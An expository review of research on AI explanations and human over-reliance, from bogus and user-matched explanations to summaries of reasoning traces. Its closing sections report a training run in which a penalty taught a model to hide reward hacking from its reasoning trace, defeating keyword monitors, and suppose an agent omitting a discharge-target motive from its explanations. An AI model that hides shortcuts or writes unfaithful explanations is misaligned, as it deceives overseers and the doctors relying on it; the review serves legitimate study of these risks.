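In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters choosing headlines with an AI assistant. Sometimes the language model explained its suggestion normally, and sometimes the researchers instructed it to give a false explanation. When participants ranked several responses side by side, they trusted the false explanations less than the normal ones. When they rated each response separately, their trust did not differ significantly between any of the types of response, and the average rating was close to 4 out of 5.

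The separate ratings are closer to the doctor's situation, because she sees one explanation at a time. But a headline has no single right answer, and Sharma and colleagues measured stated trust, not decisions. They also compared a model that was told to lie with one that was not, and assumed that the second model's explanations were faithful, which they may not have been.

Two years before their experiment on student dropout, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues tested what they called "bogus explanations", which sound plausible but have no connection to how the system works (*My, my, how can I resist you?*, 2023). Eighty people guessed whether old Eurovision songs had finished first or last. They then saw predictions presented as an AI's and could change their guesses. A program actually set the predictions so that half were right, and they often contradicted the participant. Half of the participants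 also saw an explanation with each prediction. The researchers had produced each explanation by picking a line of the lyrics at random and telling ChatGPT that this line had influenced the prediction most.

The explanations did not make people switch to the AI's answer more often. Both groups switched in only about 8% of disagreements, a rate so low that the experiment could hardly have detected a modest effect. In a questionnaire that only 31 people completed, those who had seen explanations reported slightly more trust, although they were no more willing to act on it.

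Few participants recognised that the explanations were bogus. Some explanations mentioned the singer's delivery or the tempo. Participants had learned that the AI used only the artist's name, the country and the lyrics, but none of those who commented pointed out the discrepancy. One did notice that explanations which seemed plausible individually contradicted each other. Researchers look for the same kind of contradiction when they ask a model a question in both directions, and the doctor could find it only by comparing explanations across patients. Spillner and colleagues had no group with faithful explanations, so they could not test whether people respond differently to faithful and bogus ones.

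The MIT Media Lab describes a randomised trial on misinformation in which deceptive AI explanations led people to believe false information more than they did without AI, and could persuade them more than accurate explanations did. Deceptive explanations differ from unfaithful ones, which mislead people about the AI system rather than the subject. A writer who may invent evidence for either kind of explanation has more material to choose from.

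### Explanations that match the reader's own criteria

An agent could make its explanations more convincing by learning what a doctor cares about. If she always looks at kidney function first, the agent could present kidney function as its main reason, whatever its actual reason was. Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, tested this kind of personalisation on 167 people. They inferred how much each person valued different criteria, then adjusted the explanations to match.

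Slides on the study that mei28 posted in July 2026 give the rule for the adjustment:

v(α) = α × v_user + (1 − α) × v_AI

Here v_user is the set of weights that the person gives to the criteria, v_AI is the AI's set, and v(α) is the set that the explanation presents. The researchers used five values of α, from 0 to 1. In an invented example, kidney function has a weight of 0.2 in the AI's recommendation and 0.8 in the doctor's thinking. The explanation would give the weight as 0.2 at α = 0, 0.5 at α = 0.5 and 0.8 at α = 1. As α rises, the explanation moves from the AI's weights towards the doctor's, becoming less faithful and probably more plausible.

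Participants made decisions in three tasks. In a task with objective answers and another that was a matter of taste, they agreed with the AI more often when its explanations more closely matched their own criteria. In the third, a high-stakes task, a closer match improved their ratings of the AI's explanations but not their decisions. Closer matches also made people respond more alike, so individual differences protected them less against being steered.

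The change that increased agreement had nothing to do with whether the advice was good. Matching would also deprive the doctor of a useful warning. If the agent gives little weight to kidney function in a patient whose kidneys are failing, a faithful explanation would let her see the problem, while a matched one would lead her to believe that the agent had considered what she would have. Yang and colleagues recommend combining personalised explanations with ways to verify them. Their participants found inaccurate matched explanations much less acceptable in the high-stakes task than in the matter of taste, but generally expected designers to disclose the practice in both.

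## Experiments on the effort of reading and people's willingness to make it

Most experiments so far showed people an explanation and measured what they decided. Few measured whether people had read it, though Spillner and colleagues found that many second decisions took less than five seconds. Other researchers have varied how much effort an explanation takes to use, or let people choose whether to see it.

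### Whether checking is worth the effort

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that over-reliance is partly a strategic choice, though people may not make it consciously. Researchers have often attributed it to mental shortcuts instead. A person can solve the task herself or check the AI's answer, both of which take effort, or she can accept the answer, which takes almost no effort but risks an error. An explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes solving or checking easy enough to change her choice.

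Suppose a person loses 20 units on average by accepting the AI's answer, and solving the problem alone takes her 60 units of effort. She will accept the answer unchecked if checking the explanation takes 55 units, but will check it if that takes only 5. If solving the problem takes only 10 units, she will solve it herself even without an explanation, so adding one changes little.

This could be why explanations did not reduce over-reliance in many earlier experiments. In one, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the AI explained its estimate by listing the ingredients. Checking each ingredient took about as much work as judging the whole meal.

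To vary the effort, Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes, which Fok and Weld also use to illustrate verifiability. Each maze had four exits, but only one could be reached. Easy mazes measured 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. A simulated AI suggested an exit. In most of the experiments, it was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people managed alone in pilot tests. Some people saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's path, either highlighted on the maze or written out as directions such as "left, up, right". When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

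The table compares how often people accepted wrong exits. Vasconcelos and colleagues report estimates from a statistical model, not percentages. The estimates appear to be log odds, and the last column converts them to odds ratios on that assumption.

| Mazes | More over-reliance | Less over-reliance | Estimate (95% interval) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | No explanation | Highlighted path | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) | 1.2 |
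| Medium | No explanation | Highlighted path | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) | 2.5 |
| Hard | No explanation | Highlighted path | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) | 5.7 |
| Medium | Written directions | Highlighted path | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) | 5.1 |
| Hard | Written directions | Highlighted path | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) | 5.1 |
| Hard | Bonus of 1 cent | Bonus of 50 cents | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) | 2.5 |

In hard mazes, for example, highlighting a path would lower a 50% chance of accepting a wrong exit to about 15%. In easy and medium mazes, the intervals for the effect include zero, so highlighting may have made no difference.

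Written directions did not reduce over-reliance at any level of difficulty. To check them, a person has to trace each step through the maze without losing her place, which takes about as much work as solving the maze. The directions did not increase over-reliance either. The long text in Spillner and colleagues' experiment made people switch more often, perhaps because it included reasons, which a list of turns does not.

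Vasconcelos and colleagues then made the errors more obvious. For 16 people, the highlighting stopped where the AI's path hit a wall, and for 15 others it turned blue beyond the wall. Nobody in the second group accepted a wrong exit, though each person saw only about three. This result is a best case, because the software that coloured the path already had the locations of the AI's errors. A hospital agent with that information would change its advice, but an agent without it could still flag a weaker warning sign, such as a claim for which it found no entry in the record.

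The payment result came from 114 people who earned one cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. The AI was wrong in four of the 16 mazes, so someone who would otherwise copy every answer could raise their accuracy from 75% to at most 100% by checking. That gain is worth at most an average of 12.5 cents per maze at the higher rate and 0.25 cents at the lower one.

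A final experiment measured how much 76 people valued the explanations. Participants could earn 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or 50 for solving it with an explanation as well. If they chose the explanation, the next offer for it fell to 25 credits, and if they declined, it rose to 75. Five such choices showed how many credits they would give up for an explanation. They valued highlighting 17 credits more in medium mazes than in easy ones, and 19 credits more than written directions. In medium mazes, 19 credits were worth about two cents.

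### What the maze studies leave out

These experiments did not test faithfulness, because the researchers chose the AI's answers and drew paths to match, so there was no decision process to report. They also ensured that every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. An agent's explanation of wrong advice may contain only true statements, in which case reading it carefully would not reveal the error.

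Vasconcelos and colleagues measured over-reliance and accuracy, but not how often people rejected right answers. Their results therefore apply more directly to a doctor about to accept bad advice than to one about to reject good advice. An easy check should help the second doctor too, because it can show that the advice is right, as following a path to the exit does in a maze. In an exploratory analysis, highlighting improved overall accuracy in hard mazes.

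The effect may also depend on the task. Before turning to mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues had people answer questions about one or five paragraphs of Wikipedia text, with the relevant words highlighted. They saw no large effect and stopped early. Many participants said they had skimmed for key words, so searching five paragraphs may have taken hardly more effort than searching one. A doctor can search a hospital record in the same way, so highlighting would save her less effort than it would save someone solving a maze. In pilot tests, even small changes such as adding a progress bar or giving the AI a name affected the results.

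In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos says developers have few explanation techniques that make checking an AI's answer substantially easier than doing the task.

### Hard to work out or hard to decide

A maze is hard because the search is long, but anyone who finishes it knows the answer. Medical decisions can also be hard because two answers both look reasonable. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) studied this second kind of difficulty in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* and found nearly the opposite pattern.

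They asked 200 people to read short biographies and choose each person's profession from five options, with suggestions from a real text classifier. About half also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the classifier. To measure difficulty, Zhang and colleagues used choices that people had made without the AI:

difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8

Here a is the share of people who chose the most popular answer, and 0.2 is the lowest share possible with five options. If 84% agree, the difficulty is 0.2, and if 52% agree, it is 0.6. To measure over-reliance, they used 14 biographies that the classifier got wrong and for which most volunteers in a preliminary test had chosen a different answer from the classifier's.

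Highlights reduced over-reliance when the biographies were easy. The benefit disappeared as difficulty rose, and for the hardest biographies the highlights may have increased over-reliance. A reader will notice that the highlighted words point to the wrong profession only if they can already see that the biography describes, say, a psychologist.

The type of explanation probably mattered too. A path through a maze proves that an exit is reachable, whereas highlighted words show only what influenced the classifier. But even an explanation that is easy to check may not settle a close decision. If the man's earlier culture were two years old and the laboratory had marked the result as borderline, the doctor could follow the link to the evidence but would still have to judge how much weight to give it.

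### Explanations that people would rather not see

People may also skip an explanation because they don't want to know what it contains. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, the economist Alex Chan (2026) recruited people online to act as loan officers for a private US lender. They decided how to allocate real $10,000 loans between two unemployed applicants, one rated low risk by an AI and the other high risk. They could choose whether to see the AI's ratings and whether to see an explanation of them.

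The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the ratings but only about 45% chose to see explanations. Chan also varied how participants earned their bonus. According to Altiorem's summary of the research, *Preference for explainable AI*, some received a fixed 50 cents, while others received a dollar only if the loan was repaid. People with a stake in repayment were more likely to look at the ratings but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. Altiorem describes this as a 19.5% increase, which implies that avoidance rose from about 45% to 54%.

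Reading the explanation took the same effort whatever the bonus, so effort can't explain the difference between the two groups. The explanation could reveal that the AI had penalised applicants for being female or not white. A participant who knew this would have to choose between approving a discriminatory recommendation and risking her bonus. By not reading the explanation, she could follow the rating without facing that choice. When Chan removed the demographic information or presented the explanation as purely financial, the difference between the groups faded.

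When an explanation revealed that race and gender had raised an applicant's risk rating, participants who saw it were 7.4 percentage points more likely to move towards treating the two applicants equally. Chan also allowed other people to penalise the participants. They fined participants who had accepted biased recommendations, and the fines were 51% higher for those who had chosen not to find out about the bias.

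Wilful ignorance explains only part of the avoidance, because nearly half of the people with a fixed bonus also skipped the explanation. The participants were also not professional lenders, and a dollar is a small incentive. But a hospital could create a similar conflict by rewarding the doctor's ward for early discharges. She might then prefer not to learn that the agent had chosen ceftriaxone partly to free a bed. A faithful explanation would have to include that reason, but an agent trained to write explanations that doctors open would learn to avoid such subjects.

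### Explanations that people undervalue

In another experiment, Chan removed the question of fairness and paid people for accurate predictions about a loan. An AI had rated the applicant a high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. Participants said how much they would pay for an explanation that revealed whether the gap was the reason. They then learned, for free, that the applicant had spent the gap earning a professional certificate.

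This information made the explanation more valuable. Participants now had good reason to discount the AI's rating if it was based on the gap, but not if it was based on something else, and only the explanation could show which was true. Yet the amount they would pay for the explanation fell by 25.6%, although it rose by 23.7% when Chan guided people through the reasoning. Participants apparently felt they already knew about the gap and so needed the explanation less.

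The doctor could make the same mistake. Suppose the record lists an allergy to ciprofloxacin, and the patient has just convinced her that the entry is an error. She may then feel less need to ask why the agent advises against the drug, although the error gives her more reason to ask. If the agent relied on the allergy, she can disregard its objection, but if it relied on the old culture, she should reconsider her choice.

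These findings suggest adding a term to the simple model of reading. The doctor reads an explanation if

benefit she expects > effort of reading + discomfort at what she may learn

The maze studies varied the effort and the benefit. Chan's loan experiment varied the discomfort, and his prediction experiment showed that people can misjudge the benefit. A hospital that knows only that its doctors don't open explanations can't tell whether the cause is effort, discomfort or low perceived benefit. It could find out by changing one factor at a time: shortening the explanation, removing the doctors' stake in what it might reveal, or telling them when their own knowledge would make it useful. Shorter explanations would do little to get a doctor to read them if the doctor didn't want to know about the discharge target.

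### Making explanations easier without losing content

Leaving reasons out of an explanation can make it easier to read but less faithful. *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024) avoided this problem by presenting the same content in different formats. The agent was a simulated car on a three-lane highway. It followed a small decision tree, making three checks on the situation before selecting an action. The tree was the agent's actual policy, so a drawing of it was faithful by construction.

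Each of the 231 participants saw the policy in one of four formats: the tree, a paragraph of text, a simplified and indented version of the text, or a short computer program. They watched four clips of the car and predicted what it would do next, first without the explanation and then with it. This is a human version of the simulatability test that researchers run with language models as predictors.

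People who saw the tree got about 1.3 more of the four predictions right than those who saw the simplified text, and about 1.1 more than those who saw the ordinary text. But people rated the simplified text more useful than the tree. They found the program harder to use than any other format, and one participant called it "functionally useless". Trust did not differ significantly between the formats.

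The best format also depended on the reader. Only 46 participants had any experience with computer science, and the tree's advantage over simplified text was smaller among participants with little experience. Doctors might predict a hospital's agent best from a format that engineers dislike, so the hospital would need to test the formats on doctors.

No faithful content was lost here, but Tambwekar and Gombolay did not report how long each format took to read, so their results don't show which was quickest. Their method is also hard to extend to an agent built on a language model, which has no three-question policy to draw. A tree that imitated the agent's advice would be only an approximation, and could leave out the admitting ward.

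Such an agent produces long reasoning traces. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that turns a trace into an interactive display. A second language model divides the trace into phases, such as defining the problem, finding a first solution and checking it, and then summarises each phase. Readers can click a summary to see the original text. One layout shows the phases as blocks and the other as a timeline.

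Felder and colleagues tested the system on 18 people. Each person used both layouts and the plain trace, solving a different problem with each of the three. The first two rows of the table show medians.

| | Plain trace | Blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of people's summaries (0 to 2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Perceived workload (0 to 100) | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
| Found where the model became confident | 11 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
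| Judged correctly whether the answer was right | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 |

The blocks significantly reduced perceived workload, and 17 of the 18 participants preferred one of the new layouts. Neither layout saved a significant amount of time, perhaps because people spent time exploring the display or clicking through it. The layouts also didn't help people judge whether the answer was right, but the problems were so easy that almost everyone could do this from the plain trace. One problem required only finding the number of years between two events in a short passage, yet 88% of the steps in the model's trace were for checking and refining its answer.

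The display keeps every original step available, but a reader who stops at the summaries sees only what the second model selected as important. Du and colleagues found that language models could not reliably identify the steps that affected an answer, so the summaries may emphasise the wrong ones. Felder and colleagues' system makes a trace easier to follow but can't make it more faithful, and they don't claim that the trace reflects how the model reached its answer.

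### When and how much an agent should explain

For the doctor, these results favour a short first line, with more detail available if she wants it. The agent could write that it advises against ciprofloxacin mainly because of an old culture, and link to the culture report. She can check that in seconds, while finding the report herself might take minutes. She also learns which fact the advice depends on, so she can consider whether anything she knows bears on it, without having to guess how useful a longer explanation would be.

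The first line should include any major reason that the doctor might prefer to ignore, such as the discharge target. If the agent put that reason behind a link, the doctors with the strongest motive to avoid it could do so simply by not clicking.

When the doctor already agrees with the agent, a one-line explanation is probably enough. Long explanations of every order could tire her, and participants in the Ardent experiment asked for fewer explanations as the session went on. A decision tree or a full trace suits training sessions and audits better, because people there have time to learn how the agent behaves.

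When a decision is close, highlighting more entries may not help a doctor who is unsure how to weigh them, and could make her too willing to follow the agent. The agent could instead tell her that the record doesn't settle the question and suggest a test that might. This would also counter the risk, which Chen and colleagues modelled, that easy-to-understand advice discourages people from investigating further.

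How much detail an explanation should include depends on how many doctors will still read it. Suppose doctors open a short explanation 80% of the time and gain an average of 6 units of benefit when they do. The explanation is then worth 4.8 units per recommendation. If they gain 10 units from reading a fuller explanation but open it only 40% of the time, it is worth 4 units per recommendation. A trial comparing the two should therefore include the decisions of doctors who never opened the explanation.

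## Studies of professionals and evidence from deployed systems

Most people in the experiments so far were doing an unfamiliar task for small payments. Professionals know their material and may have to answer for the result, so they might use explanations differently. Few researchers have studied explanations under working conditions. The studies that come closest measured people's decisions but not whether the explanations were faithful. Google has published figures on what one model left out of its reasoning, but these involve no human decisions.

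### Screening applications to an MIT challenge

MIT Solve runs yearly competitions for projects with a social benefit. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 people screen 48 submissions to its 2024 competition on health equity. The screeners used a standard list of criteria to decide whether each submission was good enough to advance. Some criteria were objective, meaning facts could settle them, and others were matters of judgement.

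Each screener worked under two of three conditions, assigned at random: no AI, GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the submission, or that recommendation with a written rationale. Lane and colleagues warn that these rationales are plausible narratives and don't show how the model reached its recommendation.

Wright's (2026) press account, *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, calls all 228 screeners experienced, but Lane and colleagues counted as experts only the 72 who worked for MIT Solve, sponsored it or reviewed for it. The other 156 came from the wider community.

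A competition like this has no answer key, and Lane and colleagues note that the quality of a creative idea can be hard to measure even after someone carries it out. The study therefore compared the screeners' decisions with those of an independent expert panel. A false negative was an idea that a screener rejected but the panel thought should advance, and a false positive was the reverse. An "error" here means a disagreement with the panel, which could itself have been wrong about an unusual idea.

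Screeners who had no AI made the same decision as GPT-4 54% of the time, according to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, the company Okoone's summary of the research. Agreement was roughly 75% when they saw GPT-4's recommendation, with or without a rationale. But when GPT-4 rejected a submission on subjective criteria, screeners followed it 12 percentage points more often if they saw a rationale. The rationale made no significant difference when GPT-4 recommended passing a submission or rejecting one on objective criteria.

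This pattern fits the idea that a reader who can check a claim doesn't need to be persuaded of it. A screener can check the application for a working prototype, but she can't look up whether the project is original enough. Records of mouse clicks provide some further support. When GPT-4 rejected a submission on objective criteria, screeners who clicked more were more likely to overrule it, especially if they had a rationale to examine. They may have found errors by looking harder, or they may have already doubted the recommendation and looked for grounds to reject it.

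The extra agreement did not improve decisions. In the abstract of a later version of the paper, which covers 3,002 decisions, Lane and her colleagues report that screeners with either kind of AI help did better than those with none, but that rationales brought no improvement over bare recommendations. Wright quotes a passage less favourable to rationales, in which bare recommendations "improve decision quality, whereas narrative explanations do not". In both accounts, adding a rationale to a recommendation didn't help, though they may conflict on whether people with rationales did better than people with no AI.

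The switching formula shows how this can happen. Suppose a rationale makes screeners 12 points more likely to follow a rejection, whether the rejection is right or wrong, and GPT-4 is right in a share p of these cases. The change in correct decisions is

0.12p − 0.12(1 − p) = 0.12(2p − 1)

Decisions on these submissions would improve by 6 points if p were 0.75, and not at all if p were 0.5. So either GPT-4 was right about only half of the ideas it rejected on subjective grounds, or the rationales had more effect when it was wrong, or the study was too small to detect a gain. The last explanation is plausible because the screeners' thousands of decisions covered only 48 submissions, and GPT-4 can have wrongly rejected only some of those.

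Wright reports that the rationales substantially increased false negatives, but gives no rates. Screeners also went along with the AI when it approved ideas that the experts considered sub-par, according to APH Networks' *When AI explains its decision, humans may stop thinking independently*. A false negative is usually the more serious mistake in a first round of screening, because later reviewers can still reject a weak idea but will never see a good one that was screened out. The abstract of the later version mentions signs that rationales may lead screeners to reject unconventional ideas with high potential.

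Lane and her colleagues attribute the extra agreement to how persuasive the rationales were and how consistent they were across criteria. People judging used cars reacted similarly when the AI's partial verdicts agreed. The later version also describes "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects a flawed recommendation. These were rarer with rationales, apparently because screeners read the text instead of checking the submission.

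### Right rejections with wrong reasons

MIT Solve has since deployed an AI screening tool. In 2025, MIT Solve received more than 2,900 applications, which would have taken over 190 hours to screen by hand, or about four minutes each. Its *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows* reports that the tool halved this time while maintaining evaluation quality. It also reports that AI assistance brought reviewers' evaluations closer to those of experts, and that novices benefited most.

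MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* reviews the decisions of an AI tool that screened applications and the reasons it gave for them. Among the applications that the AI passed automatically, those it had given a higher chance of passing generally received better scores from human reviewers at the next stage. Its reasons were less reliable. In 53% of the cases where the AI and the human reviewers both rejected an application, the reviewers thought that at least one of the AI's listed reasons was wrong. The most common mistakes concerned how well the idea fitted the challenge and how it used technology. Reviewers judged 63% of the AI's overall written rationales to be clear and accurate enough.

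The reviewers agreed with the decision in all of these cases. A reviewer who overruled the AI whenever it gave a faulty reason would therefore have done so in more than half of them, and let through applications that she and her colleagues thought should fail. The doctor faces the same problem if the agent recommends the right antibiotic but adds a false remark about the man's age. She has to work out whether the recommendation depends on the remark, and she could learn that only from a faithful explanation.

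The review doesn't show whether the reasons from MIT Solve's tool influenced its decisions either, because the reviewers checked only whether each reason was true. MIT Solve could test this by editing the passage a reason refers to and running the tool again.

### Doctors and laypeople looking at skin lesions

A study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 allows a more direct comparison between professionals and other people. According to Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), primary care physicians and laypeople made diagnostic decisions from pictures of skin lesions. They received an AI's prediction alone, the prediction with a language model's explanation, or the prediction with pictures of similar conditions.

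| | Prediction alone | Prediction with written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians, overall | +25.8% | +17.7% |
| Laypeople, AI right | smaller gain than with an explanation | +13.4% |
| Laypeople, AI wrong | −14.6% | −21.1% |

The figures are changes in accuracy. The difference between the physicians' two figures was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that explanations made physicians less accurate. It also gives no sign that explanations made them more accurate.

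The laypeople followed the explanations in both directions, as people did in many of the experiments on judging advice. If their figures are percentage points, advice with an explanation helps them on average only when

13.4p > 21.1(1 − p)

which means that the AI has to be right more than about 61% of the time. Explanations often made laypeople more confident as well, including when the AI was wrong. Some of the explanations drew plausible conclusions from features that were ambiguous or hard to see in the picture, and people without medical knowledge found them convincing.

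The physicians were harder to sway when an explanation conflicted with their own judgement. Explanations also brought their confidence closer to their accuracy. Comparing accuracy alone would not show this benefit. A physician who recognises that she is unsure can order a biopsy or ask a dermatologist instead of relying on a diagnosis that may be wrong.

Expertise might have this effect because it makes checking easier. If an explanation mentions an irregular border, a physician can look at the picture and judge whether the border is irregular and whether that matters. A layperson first has to learn what doctors count as irregular. Kuhle's model of checking shows how much this could change behaviour. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and accepting a wrong diagnosis does 100 units of damage. A perfect check then saves 20 units on average, so it is worthwhile for a physician who needs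 5 units of effort to do it, but not for a layperson who needs 40. The layperson is also more likely to get the check wrong.

This is an inference, since the reported comparison covers accuracy and confidence, not effort. If it is right, being a professional should offer little protection by itself where the professional can't check either. The MIT challenge fits that prediction, because the rationales affected experts and non-experts alike on the subjective criteria. The medical students in Khanna and colleagues' experiment had some training, yet explanations moved them towards wrong diagnoses about as strongly as towards right ones. The doctor with the kidney patient can use her expertise to interpret an old culture report once she has it open, but not to judge a fluent, unsourced sentence about resistance.

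An explanation can also draw a reader's attention away from the evidence. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tested this with a prototype that advised people on a nurses' shift plan. Participants welcomed the explanations, and four linked them to a greater willingness to act on the advice. But explanations did not significantly change how much of the advice participants accepted, how confident they were or how they rated the system in questionnaires. Eye tracking showed that participants who were given explanations looked more at them and less at the shift plan. The paper interprets this as a sign that the explanation replaced independent checking.

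The study also concludes that its explanations were not noticeable and concise enough to influence decisions. The eye tracking gives some reason to doubt that they were too hard to notice, since people did look at them. A more prominent explanation might draw even more attention away from the plan. A link to the relevant line of the plan would direct attention to the evidence.

### What users of commercial systems can read

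In most of these studies, people saw everything the researchers wanted to show them, but users of a commercial system see only what its developer releases. Developers often release a summary of the reasoning trace instead of the full trace.

Google, for example, first removed the full reasoning traces of its Gemini models from the API, the interface that connects the models to other software. It later replaced the traces with summaries in AI Studio, its website for trying out the models. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* reports that programmers objected because they had used the traces to find the reasoning errors behind wrong answers, and because access to the traces had been one of the advantages of Gemini 2.5 Pro over OpenAI's o1 and o3.

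Someone who appears to work at Google replied to *Massive Regression*, a complaint on Google's developer forum. They agreed that full traces are useful to programmers and said this was why Google had kept the traces in AI Studio after removing them from the API. They said Google would work on better summaries and look for ways to show more. They also suggested that access to raw reasoning could become a "critical requirement" in the longer term, as models do more within their reasoning, such as using tools, and people need to follow what happened.

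The reply also describes thought signatures, which are encrypted representations of a model's reasoning. When the model uses tools, a programmer's software can store a signature and send it back to the model at the next step. A hospital's agent built this way could carry its reasoning from one step to the next in a form the hospital can't read.

A summary takes less effort to interpret than a full trace, but a reason can be missing from the trace or dropped from the summary. Suppose the admitting ward appears in the trace in 60% of the cases where it influences the agent's advice, and the summary keeps 70% of those mentions. The doctor will then read about the ward in only 42% of the cases where it mattered. Hint tests have already found influences that appear in a model's trace but not in its answer, so losses of this kind are likely to be common. The hospital could measure them for its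 own agent only if it had the full traces to compare with the summaries.

Even the full trace may cover less of the reasoning than it once did. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model would use recurrent depth, a technique that lets it work outside the step-by-step thinking of most reasoning models. A summary of the trace can't recover steps that the model never wrote down.

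### The training penalty that reached the reasoning trace

A developer who shows traces to customers has a motive to make them pleasant to read. Evidence from Google shows that training can go wrong when it puts pressure on what a model writes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents Google's approach to the safety of that model, and Google's accompanying report describes a training run that penalised the model for reward hacking, which means earning a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. By mistake, the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning.

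Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the traces, while features of the model's solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The next table combines these figures, starting from 100 shortcuts and assuming that their number rose by the same 26% as the features that suggest them.

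| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the trace | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

On this assumption, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common, while mentioned ones fell by only a tenth. Hacking-related words fell much more, which suggests that the model also described the shortcuts it still mentioned more briefly or in milder terms. Anyone monitoring the traces by searching for these words would have concluded that the problem was shrinking when it was growing.

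The model could avoid the penalty on its reasoning by giving up shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. Shortcuts could still earn a high score, so the second option offered more reward. Google compared this run with a similar one in which the model's reasoning was no longer visible to the training process. In that run, the model kept mentioning hacking about as often as before, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change. The evidence comes from a small run that was not part of any released model, and nobody knows how large the effect would be elsewhere.

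The same thing could happen with a human reader. Suppose the hospital trains its agent on doctors' reactions while still rewarding early discharges. If doctors tend to reject explanations that mention the discharge target, the agent will probably learn to leave it out. Doctors would then accept more of the agent's advice and might rate its explanations more highly, even though it would still be choosing the same drugs.

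Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. This policy protects the reasoning trace, but a doctor mostly reads the final answer and perhaps a summary, and developers train answers to suit their readers. The policy is therefore most useful to people who can inspect the trace.

A model may also leave things out of its trace even when the trace is left alone in training. Some models can control what they write there when asked to. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro can do this better than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the benchmark for it didn't exist yet. This ability makes it less reassuring when a reason doesn't appear in the trace, though it isn't evidence that the model hides anything.

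Another approach is to change how a model learns from bad behaviour, so that it gains nothing by hiding that behaviour. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) use an automated monitor to flag attempts that look like cheating. Instead of penalising these attempts, they confine what the model learns from them to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. In their experiments, this removed both the shortcuts the monitor had caught and those it had missed, and the model still learned the intended task. They have tried the method only on small models with simple monitors. For the hospital, the equivalent would be an agent that no longer chooses drugs to free beds, and so has no discharge target to omit from its explanation.
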